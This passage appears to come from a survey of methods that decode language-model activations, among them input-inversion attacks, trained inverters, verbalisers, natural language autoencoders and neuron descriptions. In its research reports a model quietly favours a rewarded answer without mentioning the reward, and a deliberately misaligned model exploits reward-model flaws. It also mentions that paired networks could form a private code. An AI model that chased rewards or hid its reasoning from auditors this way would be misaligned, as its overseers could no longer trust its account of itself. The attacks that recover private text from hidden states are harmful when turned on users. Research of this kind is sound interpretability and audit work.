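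SIPIT, Nikolaou and colleagues' method, rounds to a token after every gradient step and tests it immediately. If the token is wrong, SIPIT excludes it and continues. On 100 of the same texts, SIPIT recovered all of them at 0.65 seconds per token, while the high-accuracy setting recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token. The slower method often gets close to the answer early but keeps optimising before it tests any token.

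Most errors in the baseline setting involved common tokens, most often "the", the comma, "and" and "of". Their embeddings lie close to many others, so a small error in the search can make a different token the nearest match. The embeddings of names, technical terms and numbers are more isolated, and the method recovered these tokens more reliably. However, the error counts are not adjusted for how often each token occurs, so the frequency of common tokens probably explains part of the pattern.

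Injectivity makes the re-encoding check much more useful for text than for images. If the recovered text reproduces all the hidden states to within rounding error, it is almost certainly the original. When Słowikowski and Majewski summed the errors over each text, the totals for correct and incorrect recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude. An attacker could therefore tell whether a recovery had succeeded without knowing the original text. The attack requires the model's weights and the hidden states at every position. The tests covered only one small model and short English texts.

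### Inverters that write out the input

A trained inverter replaces the search with a second language model that learns to write the original text from the activations that text produced. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) trained inverters on 8.8 million web passages, using activations from layer 15 of two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Ministral.

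BLEU scores measured the overlap in short word sequences between the reconstructions and the original texts, on a scale from 0 to 100. The test texts came from a different dataset. With the activations of every token, the inverters scored 95.5 for Llama and 95.9 for Ministral, close to a perfect copy. With only one token's activation, the best scores were 13.3 and 4.4. These reconstructions often had the right sentence structure but the wrong key words.

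An inverter based on Llama scored 6.5 on Llama activations, while one based on T5-Base, a much smaller model, scored 13.3 on the same activations. At least some of the loss therefore came from the inverter, so the low scores don't show that a single activation lacks the missing words.

A text inverter's mistakes are also easy to overlook, because a wrong name in its output looks as definite as a right one. The inverter learns a probability for each next token and has to choose a word even where it is uncertain, so its output is closer to a sample than to an average. An image decoder trained on squared error produces blur where it is uncertain.

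Training took about 96 GPU-hours for each inverter that used all the activations, and 192 for each one that used a single activation.

### Whose knowledge a description reflects

Other decoders, called *verbalisers*, describe an activation or answer questions about it, which could reveal what the model has worked out from the text. Li and colleagues tested one, LIT, on questions such as which currency a country uses. LIT averaged 64% correct using Llama's activations, and Llama itself averaged the same when given the text instead of the activations. A good score on such questions is therefore no evidence that a verbaliser reveals anything beyond the input.

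To separate the two models' knowledge, Li and colleagues trained the target model, but not the verbaliser, on the favourite foods, sports and other attributes of made-up people. LIT and Patchscopes, a method that needs no training, both scored zero on every attribute. The activations given to the verbalisers came only from the first half of the network, so they may not have contained these facts.

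The reverse experiment avoids this problem. Li and colleagues trained the verbaliser, rather than the target model, on the facts, so a faithful verbaliser should have scored zero. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing might explain the lowest scores. But even then, the verbaliser could only have learned the possible answers from its own training.

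### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced a method that learns to describe activations without questions and answers. *Natural language autoencoders*, the company's account for general readers, explains the reasoning. Researchers cannot check a description directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes, but they can check whether another network can rebuild the activation from the description alone.

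The technical paper is Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The method uses two modified copies of the target model:

- The *verbaliser* $V$ receives a prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's embedding. It then writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens.
- The *reconstructor* $R$ contains only the layers up to the one under study. It processes the description, and a learned linear map with an offset turns its activation at the last token into an estimate of the original.

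Training minimises the average squared error between the original activation $h$ and the estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)} \left[ \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2 \right]$$

where $z$ is the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained. A fraction of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what one would get by always guessing the average activation.

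The verbaliser and reconstructor start as copies of the target model. They first need supervised training, because the verbaliser has never received an activation as input and writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 summarises many text excerpts. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activation at the excerpt's last token, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this training, the reconstructions usually explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

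The two networks then train together:

1. The verbaliser writes descriptions of a batch of activations.
2. The reconstructor estimates each activation from its description.
3. Gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the verbaliser so that descriptions with low error become more likely.

The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because the gradient cannot pass back through a choice of words. A penalty limits how far its text can drift. After this training, the autoencoders for three Claude models explained 60–80% of the variance.

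#### Evidence that the words matter

The reconstructor checks the text much as re-encoding would, but it is separate from the network under study and changes along with the verbaliser during training. The two could therefore develop a private code, in which the words carry information unrelated to their meaning. In some early runs without the supervised stage, the text became garbled while the explained variance rose.

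To test whether the reconstructor relied on a code in the exact wording of the finished descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote them. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French reduced the explained variance only slightly. Translation would have destroyed such a code, so the reconstructor must rely mostly on the meaning.

The researchers also edited descriptions to change the model's behaviour. In one test, a prompt mentioned a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, reconstructed activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference between them to the model's activation. This produced odd answers more often than adding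 a random vector did. The edit did not mention the desired answer, so it probably changed how the model represented the reward.

#### False statements

The descriptions also contain many false statements about the input text, and training did not make them noticeably rarer. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text didn't mention. Statements about the general theme were more often true than names, quotations and other details.

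The training objective helps explain such errors. If the verbaliser names the wrong source from the right dynasty, the reconstructor still receives the correct theme, which may bring its estimate closer to the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence for this by deleting individual statements. The reconstruction error rose most when they deleted true statements, but it also rose more for false statements related to the text than for false statements unrelated to it. These differences were too noisy to show whether any particular statement was true. Repetition was a more practical guide, because statements that appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

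The researchers could check these statements against the input text. They had no such record of the model's beliefs or intentions, which they most want to learn about.

The question from Li and colleagues' experiments also arises in an audit of a deliberately misaligned model. The model had trained on fictional documents about an Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers in training. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes named the study, although the texts used to train the autoencoder never mentioned it. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the audited model, so it had learned from the same documents. The descriptions helped auditors discover why the model misbehaved, but they don't show that the activations contained the name of the study.

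### Reducing invented details

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, September 2026) tries to reduce false statements by separating inversion from question answering. Its method, AVPO, first generates text from the last token's activation, without access to the question. A separate model then answers questions using only this text. If the text doesn't contain a name, the second model should be less likely to invent one.

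The inverter first learns to reproduce the source text. It then writes eight versions for each training activation, and another model scores them. The score weights general meaning at 35%, details at 35%, and matching names and numbers at 30%. Further training makes high-scoring versions more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This process repeats for several rounds.

For activations from Llama 3.1, the average score for meaning and detail rose from 0.46 to 0.61 after four rounds, compared with 0.49 for the best earlier method. A smaller inverter based on Qwen3-4B improved more, from 0.39 to 0.62. Training only on the high-scoring versions brought little improvement, so the contrast with low-scoring ones was important.

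Qwen3-32B scored both the versions during training and the final results, so these gains may come partly from the inverter learning to suit that model. The outputs also became more repetitive. The share in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28% for the Llama inverter and from 1.5% to 37% for the Qwen inverter.

The clearest evidence about invented details comes from 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, a kind of text that was not in the training data. All the methods in this table used activations from Llama 3.1:

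| | Earlier verbalisers | AVPO before preference training | AVPO after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented a patient's name | 87–99% | 6% | 10% |
| Gave the correct name | 1–9% | 0% | 3% |
| Gave the correct sex | 99–100% | 96% | 70% |
| Recovered the key medical finding | 1–4% | 11% | 12% |

AVPO invented far fewer names, but not because of its preference training, since the rate was lowest before that training. The more likely cause is that AVPO separates inversion from answering. It mostly omitted names, and about three quarters of the names it gave after four rounds were wrong. The preference training also removed nearly all useful information about the patient's sex. Afterward, the answers were right about 70% of the time, roughly the same as answering without any text.

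Zhao and colleagues did not include natural language autoencoders in their comparison, so the study doesn't show which of the two approaches produces fewer false statements.

### Writing text from a neuron's description

A description of a single neuron is easier to test than a description of a whole activation, because you can write new text that fits the description and measure how strongly the neuron activates. In the input-synthesis test that Tigges and colleagues at Goodfire published in November 2026, text written from descriptions of Qwen's neurons activated them more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Qwen does not change during the test, unlike the reconstructor in a natural language autoencoder, so the descriptions cannot become a private code.

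However, it may be easier than it sounds to find a prompt that activates a neuron more strongly than any text in the collection. The example neuron in Pythia responded especially strongly when a prompt contained several of its triggers, which ordinary text rarely does. A writer who knows one kind of trigger could also put several in one prompt.

Tigges and colleagues also tested whether descriptions predict how strongly a neuron responds. They removed a neuron's activations, which made Qwen worse at predicting text, and then substituted activations that a model had estimated from the description. For strong activations, this restored 73% of the recoverable performance. This is harder than finding one input that strongly activates the neuron, because the estimates have to be right for many tokens in ordinary text.

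The same study found that strong activations affect the model's predictions most. Setting the weakest 92% of neuron activations to zero increased Qwen's prediction error by only 2.9%. Describing only these neurons' strong responses may therefore cover most of what affects the output.

Even a complete description of what activates a neuron can leave out what the neuron does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives the example of a neuron in Llama 3.1 that promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention "John".
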